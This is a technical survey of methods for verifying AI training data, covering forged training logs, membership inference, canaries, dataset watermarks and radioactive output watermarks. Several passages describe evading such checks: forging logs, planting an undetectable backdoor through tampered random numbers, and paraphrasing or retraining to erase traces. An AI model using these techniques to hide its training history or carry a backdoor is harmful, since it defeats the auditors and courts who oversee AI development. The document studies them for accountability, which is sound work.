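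For any tolerance above zero, the chance that every step of a log of limited length can be replaced approaches 1 as minibatches get larger. Thudi and colleagues conclude that if the developer can choose the minibatch size and keep collecting data, almost any dataset is part of a larger one that the developer can forge using a completely separate dataset.

They also tried forging in practice, on a small network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. To remove one image from the log, they generated many minibatches without it and kept the one whose update came closest to the original update. With minibatches of 1,000 images, the error was about 10⁻⁶. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ when they drew the replacements from only 1,000 images instead of the full 60,000.

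A developer with a forged training log could claim never to have used a data point, without retraining the model. Thudi and colleagues argue that neither the final weights nor the log can prove that a data point was absent from training. In their view, unlearning can be audited only by checking that the developer followed a particular procedure, and that procedure must allow outside scrutiny.

Forged logs could also help a developer dispute evidence from outputs. A membership inference test estimates from a model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) show how a model's owner could dispute a correct accusation by producing a log that omits the example. They produced valid logs that did this for at least 98.8 per cent of the examples in MNIST and 87.8 per cent of those in CIFAR-10,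 a collection of small colour photographs. The method failed for outliers, which are examples unlike the rest of the data. It might therefore be hard to forge a log that omits an unusual manuscript, although Kong and colleagues tested only images.

Later research suggests that forging is harder than these results imply. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compared the errors in forged logs with those from replaying honest logs. Honest replays differ slightly because chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. For the digit-reading network, the difference was about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of chip and 10⁻⁷ on another type. When the forger replaced a whole minibatch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error at all but one of the numerical precisions they tested, and at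 least 100 times at the other. A verifier who knew how much honest replays vary would have caught these forgeries.

When the forger replaced only one example in a minibatch of 100 and the number format was low-precision, the error was sometimes no larger than in an honest replay. Choosing the tolerance is also difficult. With one setting, an honest log from one type of chip differed by 10⁻⁶ when the researchers replayed it on another, so a verifier expecting 10⁻⁸ would have accused an honest developer of cheating.

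Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, ask how much of the space of possible data would work as a forgery at a single training step. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that this volume is at most proportional to

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values that describe a data point, and r is the number of directions in which the data can change with little effect on the update. If d − r is 20, making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the limit by a factor of 10²⁰. Somebody picking data at random would almost never find a forgery. A forger would have to construct strange examples, which a verifier might notice by comparing them with ordinary data.

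Dixit and colleagues prove that forgeries are rare, which is consistent with Thudi and colleagues' proof that they exist. But a developer who wants a forgery will search for one deliberately. The 2025 limit also gets weaker as minibatches grow, because each example then has less effect on the average. In a minibatch of 1,000, a replacement example's update can differ from the original's by 1,000 times the tolerance and still pass. Dixit and colleagues leave open whether a forger could let the weights drift at one step and correct them later.

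Both critiques also depend on the verifier having a training log. Suliman and colleagues catch the forger by replaying training steps, and Dixit and colleagues suggest examining the data the developer says it used. A verifier with only the finished weights has neither the intermediate steps nor the claimed data, and one with only outputs has even less. The critiques support checking training records, but not inferring a model's training history from its outputs.

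Goldwasser and colleagues also show that, for a simple type of network with one hidden layer, a trainer can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still plant a backdoor by tampering only with the algorithm's random numbers. Someone with all the weights and training data could not efficiently detect the backdoor, assuming that certain mathematical problems about lattices are as hard as cryptographers believe. Nobody has shown this for the large networks behind current language models. But a verifier checking how a model was trained would need to know where the random numbers came from, and might have to supply them.

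### Positive evidence and negative claims

Positive detections, however many there are, cannot establish a negative claim, such as that a developer used none of a publisher's books.

Suppose a developer declares 1,000 datasets and a verifier finds convincing evidence in the model's outputs that the model was trained on all of them. A developer that also used a forbidden 1,001st dataset could pass the same tests, so the evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for the claim that the developer used no other data. Harack and colleagues list this uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the challenges of verifying AI agreements.

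Disproving a claim that a model wasn't trained on certain data is much easier than proving it. If a developer says it used none of a publisher's books, but its model recites a chapter found only in one of them, that one output shows that something is wrong with the claim. Output tests are therefore more useful for catching violations than for clearing a developer of suspicion.

If a test would probably have found the books, a negative result is evidence that the developer didn't use them. In the invented figures below, the verifier starts out 80 per cent sure that the developer left the books out, and a test with a 1 per cent false alarm rate finds nothing.

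| Chance that the test detects the books if the developer used them | Likelihood ratio when it finds nothing | Verifier's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 9.9 | 97.5 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 2.0 | 88.8 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 1.04 | 80.7 per cent |

The first row shows that outputs can sometimes support a negative claim well. But the verifier has to know the detection rate for a developer that is trying to hide the books. A rate measured on models from cooperative developers could be much too high for a developer that blocks long quotations or trains its model not to produce them. The result also applies only to the books in the test. If the rule forbids pirated books in general, the verifier needs a test that would detect any of them, including titles it doesn't know to look for.

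Outputs are least useful for checking claims about computing power and other training runs. A developer could train a forbidden model, keep it for internal use or delete it, and then release a different model that follows every rule. Tests of the released model would find no violation. To rule out a hidden training run, a verifier would have to account for the hardware that could have carried it out.

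## When a model's behaviour can prove that particular data was used

A training-data proof is evidence meant to convince a third party, such as a judge, that a developer trained a model on particular data. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) note in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that a model could do this after training only on web pages about the books. A proof needs a low false-positive rate, meaning that the model would very rarely behave as it did if the developer had left the data out. Whoever brings the claim has to show that the rate is low to somebody who trusts neither side.

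### Membership inference

Membership inference usually starts from the model's loss on a text, the prediction error that training reduces. A very low loss suggests that the text was in the training data. But loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A standard legal disclaimer will have a low loss in almost any model, so more careful tests compare the suspect model's loss with that of reference models trained without the text.

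A test's false-positive rate is the share of models trained without a text that the test would still flag. In a laboratory, researchers can measure this rate by training many small models without the text and counting how many the test flags. Zhang and colleagues define the null hypothesis precisely by imagining that the developer collected the text and then tossed a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. They argue that nobody can measure the false-positive rate for a large commercial model. An outsider would need the rest of the training data, the exact training procedure and enough money to repeat the training run many times.

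### Shortcuts that fail

A common shortcut for estimating the rate of false alarms is to run the test on texts published after the developer finished collecting data. The model cannot have trained on them, so any that the test flags are false alarms. But newer texts differ from older ones in topic and style, so a low rate of false alarms on them is weak evidence of a low rate on older ones. *Uncovering the Tells* acknowledges the same weakness in its own comparison.

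*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such comparisons can be. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. A loss-based test ranked a training title above an unseen one more than 95 per cent of the time when the unseen titles came from Donald Trump's second term, but about 60 per cent of the time when they also came from the Biden years. Giving more weight to unseen titles that resembled the training titles removed most of the error. This correction works only if the two groups overlap, and it measures a test's average performance, so it cannot settle whether a particular title was in the training data.

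Even a perfectly matched set of new articles would test only one model. Suppose half of all models trained without a particular article would have a low loss on it, while no model has a low loss on the comparison articles. The false-positive rate for that article would be 50 per cent, but the comparison would estimate it as zero.

Some researchers try to "debias" the comparison by using texts from just before and just after the model's cutoff date, the official end of its training data. Meeus and colleagues did this for OpenLLaMA, an openly available model, using arXiv papers posted in the month before the cutoff and the month after. Simple classifiers could not tell the two sets apart. Zhang and colleagues object that the method covers only material published around the cutoff. They also say that official cutoffs are unreliable, since OpenAI acknowledges that its training data may include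 later material. The test can also miss real use. If the developer last copied arXiv a year before the cutoff, the training data would contain thousands of older papers but none of the ones tested.

An author could instead compare how well a model predicts a published text and its unpublished drafts. However, the final version is usually more polished, so a model may predict it better without having trained on it. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list, so that the first book was as likely to be about Leo Osborne as about Harry Potter. A developer that removed every excerpt of the books from its training data would still train on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan sites about Harry Potter. Its model would predict the real text better than the Leo Osborne version, and the test would wrongly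 indicate that the developer had used the books. A fair comparison would need a model trained in a world where Rowling had published the Leo Osborne version and everyone had written about that instead.

### What retraining would and would not solve

Even if a publisher could afford to train the missing models, near copies would still cause false positives. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, using 200 news articles that other outlets had republished in slightly different form. They fine-tuned 128 copies of a language model, including or omitting each article at random, and set the test to a false-positive rate of 1 per cent using models trained on neither the article nor its near copies. When the training data contained near copies but not the article itself, the test flagged the article 99.7 per cent of the time.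 For articles with no near copies, the false-positive rate stayed close to 1 per cent. Removing the closest duplicates and retraining did not help much, because less similar versions remained.

*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes how this could play out in court. An auditor presents a list of images that the developer allegedly used. The developer then produces similar images that were certainly not in the training data and shows the judge that the test flags those too. On such images, Rezaei and Liu measured false-positive rates up to several thousand times the overall rate. They compare this to the forensic matching of bullets to guns. Examiners made false matches 0.02 per cent of the time in studies where the right gun was always among the candidates, and 1.5 per cent of the time in a study without that guarantee.

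Proof is also harder when data leaves only a faint trace in the model. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had a nearly ideal comparison. They repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model's data and methods. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. The institute's own model, trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions, showed what would have happened otherwise.

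When a document was new to the model and inserted once, the model's predictions improved more on it than on its partner in 85.4 per cent of pairs. But the size of the improvement varied so much that a test with a 1 per cent false-positive rate caught only 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score and setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised this to 31.4 per cent. Short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange were much easier to detect than research papers.

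Collections are easier to test than single documents. In the same experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80 per cent chance of detection at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The test needed 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier public version of the model, which is closer to what an outsider might have. The comparison documents must be of the same kind as the documents being tested. When the researchers compared 13 research papers they had not inserted with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly flagged the papers in more than 99.9 per cent of trials, because training on other research papers had improved the model's predictions for the whole genre.

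### A marker chosen at random

A publisher can avoid the need for missing models by adding something random to its own data. Before publishing an article, it draws a marker x at random from a set X, with every member equally likely, and includes x in the article. Later it measures the suspect model's loss on every member of X and ranks them, with the lowest loss first. If the publisher accuses the developer only when x is among the top k, then

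false-positive rate ≤ k/|X|

where |X| is the number of possible markers. To see why, take any model whose training did not depend on which marker the publisher drew. At most k members of X can be in that model's top k, so a random draw lands on one of them with probability at most k/|X|. This is true of every such model, so it is also true on average over all possible training runs.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news provider that adds a random nine-digit identifier, such as 456-844-200, to each article. There are a billion possible identifiers. If the real one is among the 10 million with the lowest loss, the chance that a model not trained on the articles would produce such a result is at most 1 per cent. If it is among the lowest 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. Instead of testing all billion, the provider can compare the real identifier with 999 others drawn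 at random. If the real one has the lowest loss, the chance is at most one in 1,000.

The bound holds even though a model may well have odd preferences for certain numbers, because the publisher drew its number without knowing those preferences and could only have hit a favoured one by luck. A publisher that looked at the model before choosing its marker, set of alternatives or threshold could make almost any developer look guilty. A judge would therefore want a record, made before the model's training, of how the publisher drew the marker.

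The bound also covers only one test, and the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests, as it does when a verifier searches many passages for a watermark. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) reports that a method for marking image data can look reliable when one owner tests a model but still produce false claims when many owners test the same model.

### Canaries

A random marker planted for this purpose is called a canary. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding it in the code of a web page, where crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it. If the canary were visible, other websites might republish it along with the article, and the model could learn it from them. The test would then show that the canary was somewhere in the training data, but not that the developer had copied the publisher's own page.

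If a developer's cleaning software deletes the hidden text before training, the test will probably find nothing. The publisher may then miss a real use of its articles, but the risk of a false accusation does not rise. A canary that appears only once may also affect the model too little to be detected. In the OLMo experiment, a test with a 1 per cent false-positive rate detected about 6 per cent of research papers inserted once and 79 per cent of those inserted eight times, although the second figure is based on only about 100 pairs. Repeating the same canary across many pages should therefore make it easier to detect.

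### Watermarked data

A data owner can also spread a random pattern through a whole dataset instead of planting one string. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) describes a method in which the owner draws 250 pairs of fairly common words at random and keeps the list secret. A language model then makes small edits to the dataset so that the two words in each pair appear together more often. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it to write thousands of sample questions and measures how much more often each pair appears together in them than in the original dataset.

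Suppose that 2 per cent of all the pairs the owner could have drawn exceed some threshold. A random list of 250 should then contain about five such pairs. If the secret list contains 15, the probability of finding at least that many by chance is about 2 in 10,000. This calculation holds for any model whose training did not depend on the list, because it relies only on the randomness of the owner's draw. Some other methods rely on further assumptions, and Huang and colleagues found that another test, STAMP, could flag models that had not been trained on the data in question more often than its stated error rate.

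They fine-tuned four models on three marked sets of exam questions and detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs at a 5 per cent false-positive rate. Detection still worked when the marked questions made up less than 5 per cent of the fine-tuning text. The models trained on each question three times, so the mark might be much weaker after pretraining, where a dataset is a tiny part of the total and may appear only once.

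Developers can also rewrite data before training. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning models on paraphrases that kept the original texts' meaning made membership inference much less accurate. The word-pair mark survived light edits, such as deleted words and synonyms, with only a modest loss, but a thorough paraphrase might remove it because the mark depends on particular words.

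### Extracting long passages

Canaries and watermarks work only if the owner added them before the developer collected the data. For older material, the strongest evidence is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate as roughly

|P|/|U|

where |P| is the number of prompts the tester could have tried and |U| is the number of plausible continuations. The prompt "1 2 3 4" has one obvious continuation, so a model that answers "5 6 7 8" proves nothing. Nor does a model that repeats a string the tester included in the prompt. But the opening of a *New York Times* article about Russian bounties on coalition soldiers could continue in countless ways, and ChatGPT had memorised the actual continuation.

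A passage of 50 tokens has about 10¹⁵ possible versions even if there are only two plausible choices at each step. A tester who tried a million prompts would then have roughly a one in a billion chance of getting the right version from a model that had not learned it. This estimate assumes that all the versions are equally likely beforehand, which is never quite true, and nobody can count them exactly. It is therefore less rigorous than the bound for random markers, although for a long and unusual passage even a large error would hardly matter. If other websites had quoted the passage, the model could have learned it from them instead.

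### The order of the training data

Developers normally shuffle their training data, and the resulting random order can serve as a marker. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this marker to test whether one model descends from another, for example when a developer suspects that a rival's chatbot is a fine-tuned version of the developer's openly released model.

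Language models tend to retain more from texts that came late in training. The developer therefore runs a sample of its training texts through the rival's model and checks whether the model predicts the later texts better than the earlier ones. If the rival built its model independently, any correlation between the developer's shuffled order and how well the model predicts the texts is due to chance. The p-value is exact for the same reason as with a random identifier, even if both companies trained on the same documents.

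The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the developer can test very many texts. With a million texts, a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard deviations above zero. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that others had made by fine-tuning Pythia and OLMo, two model families with published training data. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million. In the three weakest cases, fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

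The developer can also test a rival's text without access to the rival's model, but this is harder. One method looks for phrases that match different parts of the training data and needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred, but the developer must repeat the last part of its training run several times with the data reshuffled. Most experiments with that method used very small models.

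The order test also uncovered an error in a developer's account of its training. According to the documentation, a Pythia model often used to study training had learned from a version of its dataset without duplicates. Its predictions instead matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. Kuditipudi and colleagues could discover this because the order of both versions was public. Most commercial developers keep the order of their data secret, so an outsider could not run the test without their help. The researchers suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only part of its data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

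### Beyond the marked data

A publisher that finds its canary in a model has strong evidence that the model was trained on the pages that carried it. The publisher may reasonably suspect that the developer copied the rest of its website too, but the k/|X| bound does not cover unmarked pages or other publishers' work. A positive result also never rules out that the developer used further data.

In the OLMo experiment, the average strength of a trace grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies of the data used in training, from one copy to 32. But Banaei and colleagues had a nearly identical model to measure against, and they knew the training schedule, which affects how quickly a trace fades. An outsider with neither could not reliably estimate the number of copies, let alone the size of the whole dataset or the computing power used to train the model.

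A trace also does not identify the training procedure. About 89 per cent of the average effect in the OLMo experiment remained after the model's official post-training, so a released model can still provide evidence about earlier stages. But a regulator who found the trace would not know whether the developer had carried out the safety fine-tuning it promised, or whether it had permission to use the data. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* treats permission as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

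Courts do not always need evidence from the model. Ertan and colleagues note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 US case about training on books, the judge relied on documents and the company's admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model's behaviour. When a dispute depends on one exact text and near copies may exist, Liu and colleagues recommend checking the training set itself, signed lists of its contents, or logs of what the developer accessed.

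## Traces that watermarked text leaves in models trained on it

When a company watermarks its model's output, it also marks any training data that other developers make from that output. A model trained on the marked text comes to slightly favour the tokens that the watermark's key selects, and the company can test for that preference. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) calls this property radioactivity, a term from earlier research on images. Radioactivity is the only case in which a watermark designed for labelling text gives direct evidence about a model's training.

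### How a student picks up the mark

The key determines which tokens the watermark favours after each short run of tokens, called the window. Suppose the window is two tokens long and the key favours "grey" over "overcast" after "cold and". If the two words started out equally likely, as in the earlier green-list example, the teacher would write "grey" after "cold and" 88 per cent of the time. A student trained on this text learns this preference as it learns any other pattern.

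Watermarks that leave the average output unchanged, such as SynthID-Text, also leave a trace in models trained on the marked text. They preserve the original model's probabilities on average over all possible keys, but the training text is generated with one particular key, which favours the same tokens whenever the same preceding tokens recur. In the paper introducing TextSeal, Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on roughly 2,000 watermarked maths solutions from a larger one, once each with Aaronson's scheme, SynthID-Text and TextSeal. Using the small model's weights and training text, they detected all three watermarks, with a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ for TextSeal.

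The student learns the key's preferences only for windows that occurred in its training text, not the key itself, because the preferences after "cold and" are unrelated to those after "warm and". An ordinary watermark detector therefore finds little in the student's own output. Longer windows weaken the trace further, because there are more possible windows and each recurs less often. In 2024, Sander and colleagues trained students entirely on watermarked text and scored 30,000 tokens of their output. The typical p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ for a window of one token, 10⁻¹⁰ for two tokens and 0.04 for four.

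### The 2024 tests

Developers often fine-tune a model on questions and answers written by someone else's chatbot. The main 2024 experiment imitated this practice. The researchers used Llama-2-chat, an open model from Meta, to generate 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. They then fine-tuned the older Llama-1 on mixtures in which the watermarked share ranged from zero to 100 per cent.

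A company that has the student's weights can feed marked text through the student, record the student's top prediction at each position, and count how many of these predictions are green. The marked text recreates the exact windows after which the student might have learned a preference. With only black-box access, the company has to ask the student questions and score the answers, counting only tokens whose window also appears in the teacher's marked text. The black-box test scored 600,000 tokens, which would take around 10,000 queries to collect.

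The results also depended on whether the company had kept the text that the student trained on.

| What the company can see | It has the student's training text | It has only other text made with the same key |
|---|---|---|
| The student's weights | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1 per cent marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5 per cent marked |
| The student's answers | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1 per cent marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with about 10 per cent marked |

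The right-hand column is more realistic, because a developer that copies a model's answers can use other people's accounts to hide its identity. With access to the weights of the developer's model, the company whose model was copied could still get a p-value below 1 in 100,000 when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning text was watermarked.

These p-values are valid only if the test counts each piece of evidence once. The company's questions may contain marked text, and a student that repeats a phrase from a question will appear to have been trained on marked text. When the researchers left such repetitions in, the black-box test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never been trained on marked text. After they removed the repetitions, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such models.

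Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, describe two other sources of false alarms. One is that a key may happen to favour common phrases, so that unmarked text contains 50.5 per cent green tokens instead of 50. This hardly matters in a short passage, but over a million tokens the excess is ten standard deviations. They therefore tried 50 keys and chose the one that performed best on unmarked text. A company that has been marking its output for months cannot change the key for that text.

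The test can also give false positives with WaterMax, a scheme that writes several versions of a passage and keeps the one with the most green tokens. A model that was never trained on the watermarked text but writes in a similar way will tend to predict those same tokens. When WaterMax text was run through a model with no exposure to the watermark, the test gave a p-value of one in a million. With ordinary green lists, it correctly found no sign of exposure.

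### Watermark Basins

The 2024 black-box test works only where exact windows recur. *Watermark Basins* (2026), by Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta, presents a test that avoids this limitation. The researchers first compared two student models trained in the same way on the same maths problems, one with watermarked solutions and one with unwatermarked solutions. Training moved both models' weights in a common direction, which reflected learning the task. The weights of the model trained on watermarked solutions also moved slightly in a second direction, which depended on the watermark key. A small change to the weights along the key's direction made the signal disappear, but much larger changes along the task direction left it detectable. The researchers use the term "watermark basin" for the region where the signal survives.

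A company with only black-box access has to look for the key's direction in the suspect model's writing. It asks the model 1,900 questions about one subject, such as maths, and passes the answers to a probe, a small model that has never seen the watermark. It then calculates the gradient that training would use, which shows how the probe's weights would have to change to make those answers more likely. The average gradient gives the direction in which the suspect model's writing would push the probe's weights.

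The company repeats the calculation for its own model's answers marked with the real key, then for answers marked with each of 999 decoy keys. It draws the decoy keys at random in the same way as the real key but has never used them for its public output.

These gradients start out similar because they all come from step-by-step maths solutions. To remove what they share, the researchers had 43 ordinary models answer similar questions and found the 100 directions that accounted for most of the variation in those models' gradients. They then deleted these directions from every gradient. An invented example, with three numbers per gradient instead of the real 8,192, shows why this helps. The first number reflects the task. Similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.

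| Source of the text | Gradient | Similarity to the suspect | Similarity without the first number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | (10, 1, 0) | | |
| Teacher, real key | (10, 1, 1) | 0.995 | 0.71 |
| Teacher, decoy key | (10, −1, 1) | 0.975 | −0.71 |

Finally, the company ranks the keys by their similarity to the suspect:

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / (1 + number of decoys)

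If the real key scores higher than all 999 decoys, the p-value is 1/1,000. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model's answers on the chosen subject contain no information about the real key. Under that hypothesis, the real key is one of 1,000 random draws and is equally likely to take any rank, as with a randomly drawn identifier in a news article. A very low p-value is therefore evidence that the suspect model learned from text made with that key.

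For the main experiment, Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students for each window length, 50 from each of 24 architectures with between 135 million and 8.2 billion weights. Every student learned maths from the same teacher's watermarked solutions. The table shows the share of students that each test detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

| Window | Watermark Basins | 2024 black-box test |
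|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 79 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 2 tokens | 66 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 3 tokens | 45 per cent | 1.3 per cent |

Most of the students that the new test missed had failed to learn the maths. With a window of three tokens, it detected 88 per cent of students based on a Qwen3 model that solved about nine in ten school maths problems. It detected at most 4 per cent of the smallest students, which solved almost none. The 2024 test did better on a few weak students. With a window of one token, it detected 88 per cent of students based on Gemma-2-2B, while the new test detected 7 per cent.

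In a smaller experiment with SynthID-Text, the basis of Claude's watermark, the new test detected 78 per cent of the 50 student models with a window of three tokens. That figure may not apply to Claude. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not disclosed its version's settings, which affect how strong a trace the text would leave.

The ranking argument guarantees the false-positive rate only on average over all the keys a company might have drawn, but the company has just one. Chang and colleagues tested 1,000 keys on ordinary models at a nominal false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The median key wrongly flagged 4.3 per cent of cases, and the worst flagged between 23 and 26 per cent, depending on the window. If all the keys were equally reliable, the worst of 1,000 would probably reach about 13 per cent by chance in a sample of that size, but not 23. A company should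 therefore test its own key on models it knows were not trained on its watermarked text before it accuses anybody.

A regulator could not run this test alone, because it requires generating hundreds of answers from the teacher model with each decoy key, and normally only the teacher's owner can do that. A court would have to rely on evidence from the accusing company or appoint an expert to whom the company gives access. Preparing the keys took about 450 hours on a single graphics processor, and testing each suspect model then took less than two hours.

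### When the trace is hard to see

In the main experiment, every solution the student models trained on was watermarked. When the share varied, the new test, with a window of three tokens and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, did no better than chance if at most 10 per cent of the solutions were watermarked. It detected more than 90 per cent of the student models once the share reached 75 per cent.

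The company also has to ask questions on the right subject. Chang and colleagues used different kinds of question to test 100 students that had all learned from one collection of maths problems. At the same window and false-positive rate, they detected 83 per cent of the students with new problems from that collection, 38 per cent with problems from another maths dataset, 10 per cent with school word problems and 4 per cent with programming questions. With general conversation they detected 1 per cent, which is no better than chance.

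Later training can hide the trace without erasing it. After the researchers fine-tuned the students again on unmarked code and science solutions, the black-box test detected only 1 per cent of them, but a test that used the weights still detected 95 per cent. The second test had a large advantage because the researchers gave each student the exact marked solutions it had trained on, which a real accuser might not have. Reinforcement learning had much less effect, and the black-box test still detected at least 93 per cent of students afterwards.

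A developer that deliberately tries to remove such traces can weaken them, sometimes without making its model worse.

### Marks in reasoning, habits and scores

A company can also mark its output with something more noticeable than word frequencies. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, put the signal in reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that many models write before an answer. A second model rewrote 10 per cent of the teacher's traces to include a secret association between a trigger and a target. A student that learned from the traces would then produce the target when given the trigger. The researchers tested this on three students, with 100 trials for each number of questions.

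| Student | Detected with 5 questions | Detected with 20 questions | False alarms with 5 and 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 0 and 2 per cent |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55 per cent | 99 per cent | 0 and 0 per cent |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98 per cent | 100 per cent | 0 and 0 per cent |

This needs far fewer questions than a test of word frequencies. The evidence on false alarms is weaker, since a test with a true false-alarm rate of 3 per cent would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing no false alarms in 100 trials. A company could get a firmer bound on that rate by drawing the target at random from a very large set and recording the draw, as a publisher would with a canary.

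In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model hidden instructions to end its answers with a follow-up question, and students trained on those answers picked up this conversational habit. In a first experiment with a teacher and student from the same family, 99.56 per cent of the student's answers ended in a question mark, compared with 5.09 per cent for a student trained on ordinary answers. The researchers then trained 63 students, including controls, from three families of base models and had another model judge their answers to black-box queries. Gemma students showed the habit at 88.9 per cent of the teacher's rate, OLMo students at 80.9 per cent and Qwen students at 45.2 per cent.

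A habit such as asking follow-up questions survives distillation well, but it is weaker evidence than a watermark of where the student model learned it. Many chatbots ask follow-up questions, and a developer might have trained its model to do so for commercial reasons. The habit also wasn't chosen at random, as a watermark key is, so there is no equivalent of decoy keys for estimating how often a model that never trained on the teacher's outputs would show it.

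A student model can also learn from a stronger model's scores. The student writes answers, the stronger model scores them, and training rewards the high-scoring ones. An output watermark cannot leave a trace here, because the student is not trained on the stronger model's text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Radioactive Feedback*, instead hid a signal in the scores. Their evaluator used a secret list of preferences between equally acceptable choices, such as two ways of structuring a program. It raised a good answer's score by 5 per cent of the maximum when the answer matched the list and lowered it by the same amount when the answer contradicted it.

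Students trained on these scores gradually adopted the preferences. In their final test, Li and colleagues detected all eight marked students at the 1 per cent level, and all 40 control models stayed below the threshold. These samples are small, and a method that detected only 70 per cent of marked students would still find all eight about 6 per cent of the time.

Authors can mark their own writing too, by having a language model rephrase it with a watermark before they publish it. Fernandez and colleagues found that this works well for books and encyclopedia articles but poorly for code, which must still work after it is rephrased. Rephrasing also changes the words. In one rephrased passage of *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge's "very low fire" also had flames "burning with a fierce intensity". A trace of the author's watermark key in a model would be evidence that the model was trained on the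 rephrased edition, but not that it was trained on older copies of the original.

### Deliberate distillation or accidental exposure

A positive result from a valid watermark test shows that a model was exposed to text watermarked with a particular key, but not that its developer set out to distil the watermarking company's model.

People publish chatbot answers in articles, forum posts and software documentation, and programs that collect training data from the web copy those pages along with the rest. Since August 2026, some of that text has carried Claude's watermark. A developer may also pay people to write examples and receive a chatbot's answers instead, as Sander and colleagues mentioned in 2024, or download a public dataset without knowing which model wrote it.

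None of these studies tests whether marked text scattered across the web leaves a detectable trace, so what follows is inference. Dilution may hide any trace, because the new black-box test found nothing when 10 per cent of a small fine-tuning set was marked, and one company's marked text is probably a far smaller share of the web. But a small share can still be a lot of text. If one token in 10,000 of a trillion-token collection were marked with the same key, the collection would contain 100 million marked tokens, about seven times the whole dataset in the 2024 experiment. Nobody has established whether the share or the amount matters more in pretraining, so an accuser cannot rule out accidental exposure just because marked pages are rare.

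The pattern of results may favour one explanation. Stray web pages would probably leave weak traces across many subjects. A strong trace confined to competition maths would fit a student model trained on thousands of maths solutions. Even then, someone other than the developer could have collected the solutions and posted them online. Records of bulk queries from the developer's accounts, or the developer's internal messages, would be much better evidence of intent.

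The trace could also have come through a third model. If one developer distils a watermarked teacher and another then trains on the first developer's model, the second developer's model might pick up some of the key's preferences. This is also an inference, but the null hypothesis in *Watermark Basins* is only that the suspect model's answers do not depend on the key, so rejecting it would not show whether the trace came directly from the watermarked teacher or through another model.

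### How much marked text, and under what terms

The p-value depends on how the student trained and how much text the company scored, as well as on how much marked text the developer used, so a tiny p-value doesn't necessarily mean that the developer used a lot. In the 2024 experiments, Sander and colleagues fine-tuned students on the same fully marked data and changed only the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Multiplying it by ten lowered the typical p-value from about 10⁻³² to 10⁻⁵⁸. Similarly, when Chang and colleagues varied the size of the add-on through which they fine-tuned the student, detection rose from 16 to 100 per cent with the same marked solutions. An outsider who doesn't know these settings cannot infer the share of marked text from the p-value.

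A trace shows that the model learned from marked text, but it also doesn't show that the developer broke a rule. The developer might have had a licence, or the text might have come from its own earlier model. If the text came from another company's model, that company's terms might forbid training a competing chatbot but allow training a small classifier. To decide such a case, a judge would need the contract and evidence of how the developer obtained the text.

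### Why a negative result clears nobody

With a three-token window and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the new black-box test missed 55 per cent of the student models in the main experiment. A regulator who put the chance of distillation at 50 per cent before the test would still put it at about 36 per cent after a negative result. This calculation favours the test, because it assumes that the developer trained only on marked solutions, the company tested the right subject and no later training had hidden the trace.

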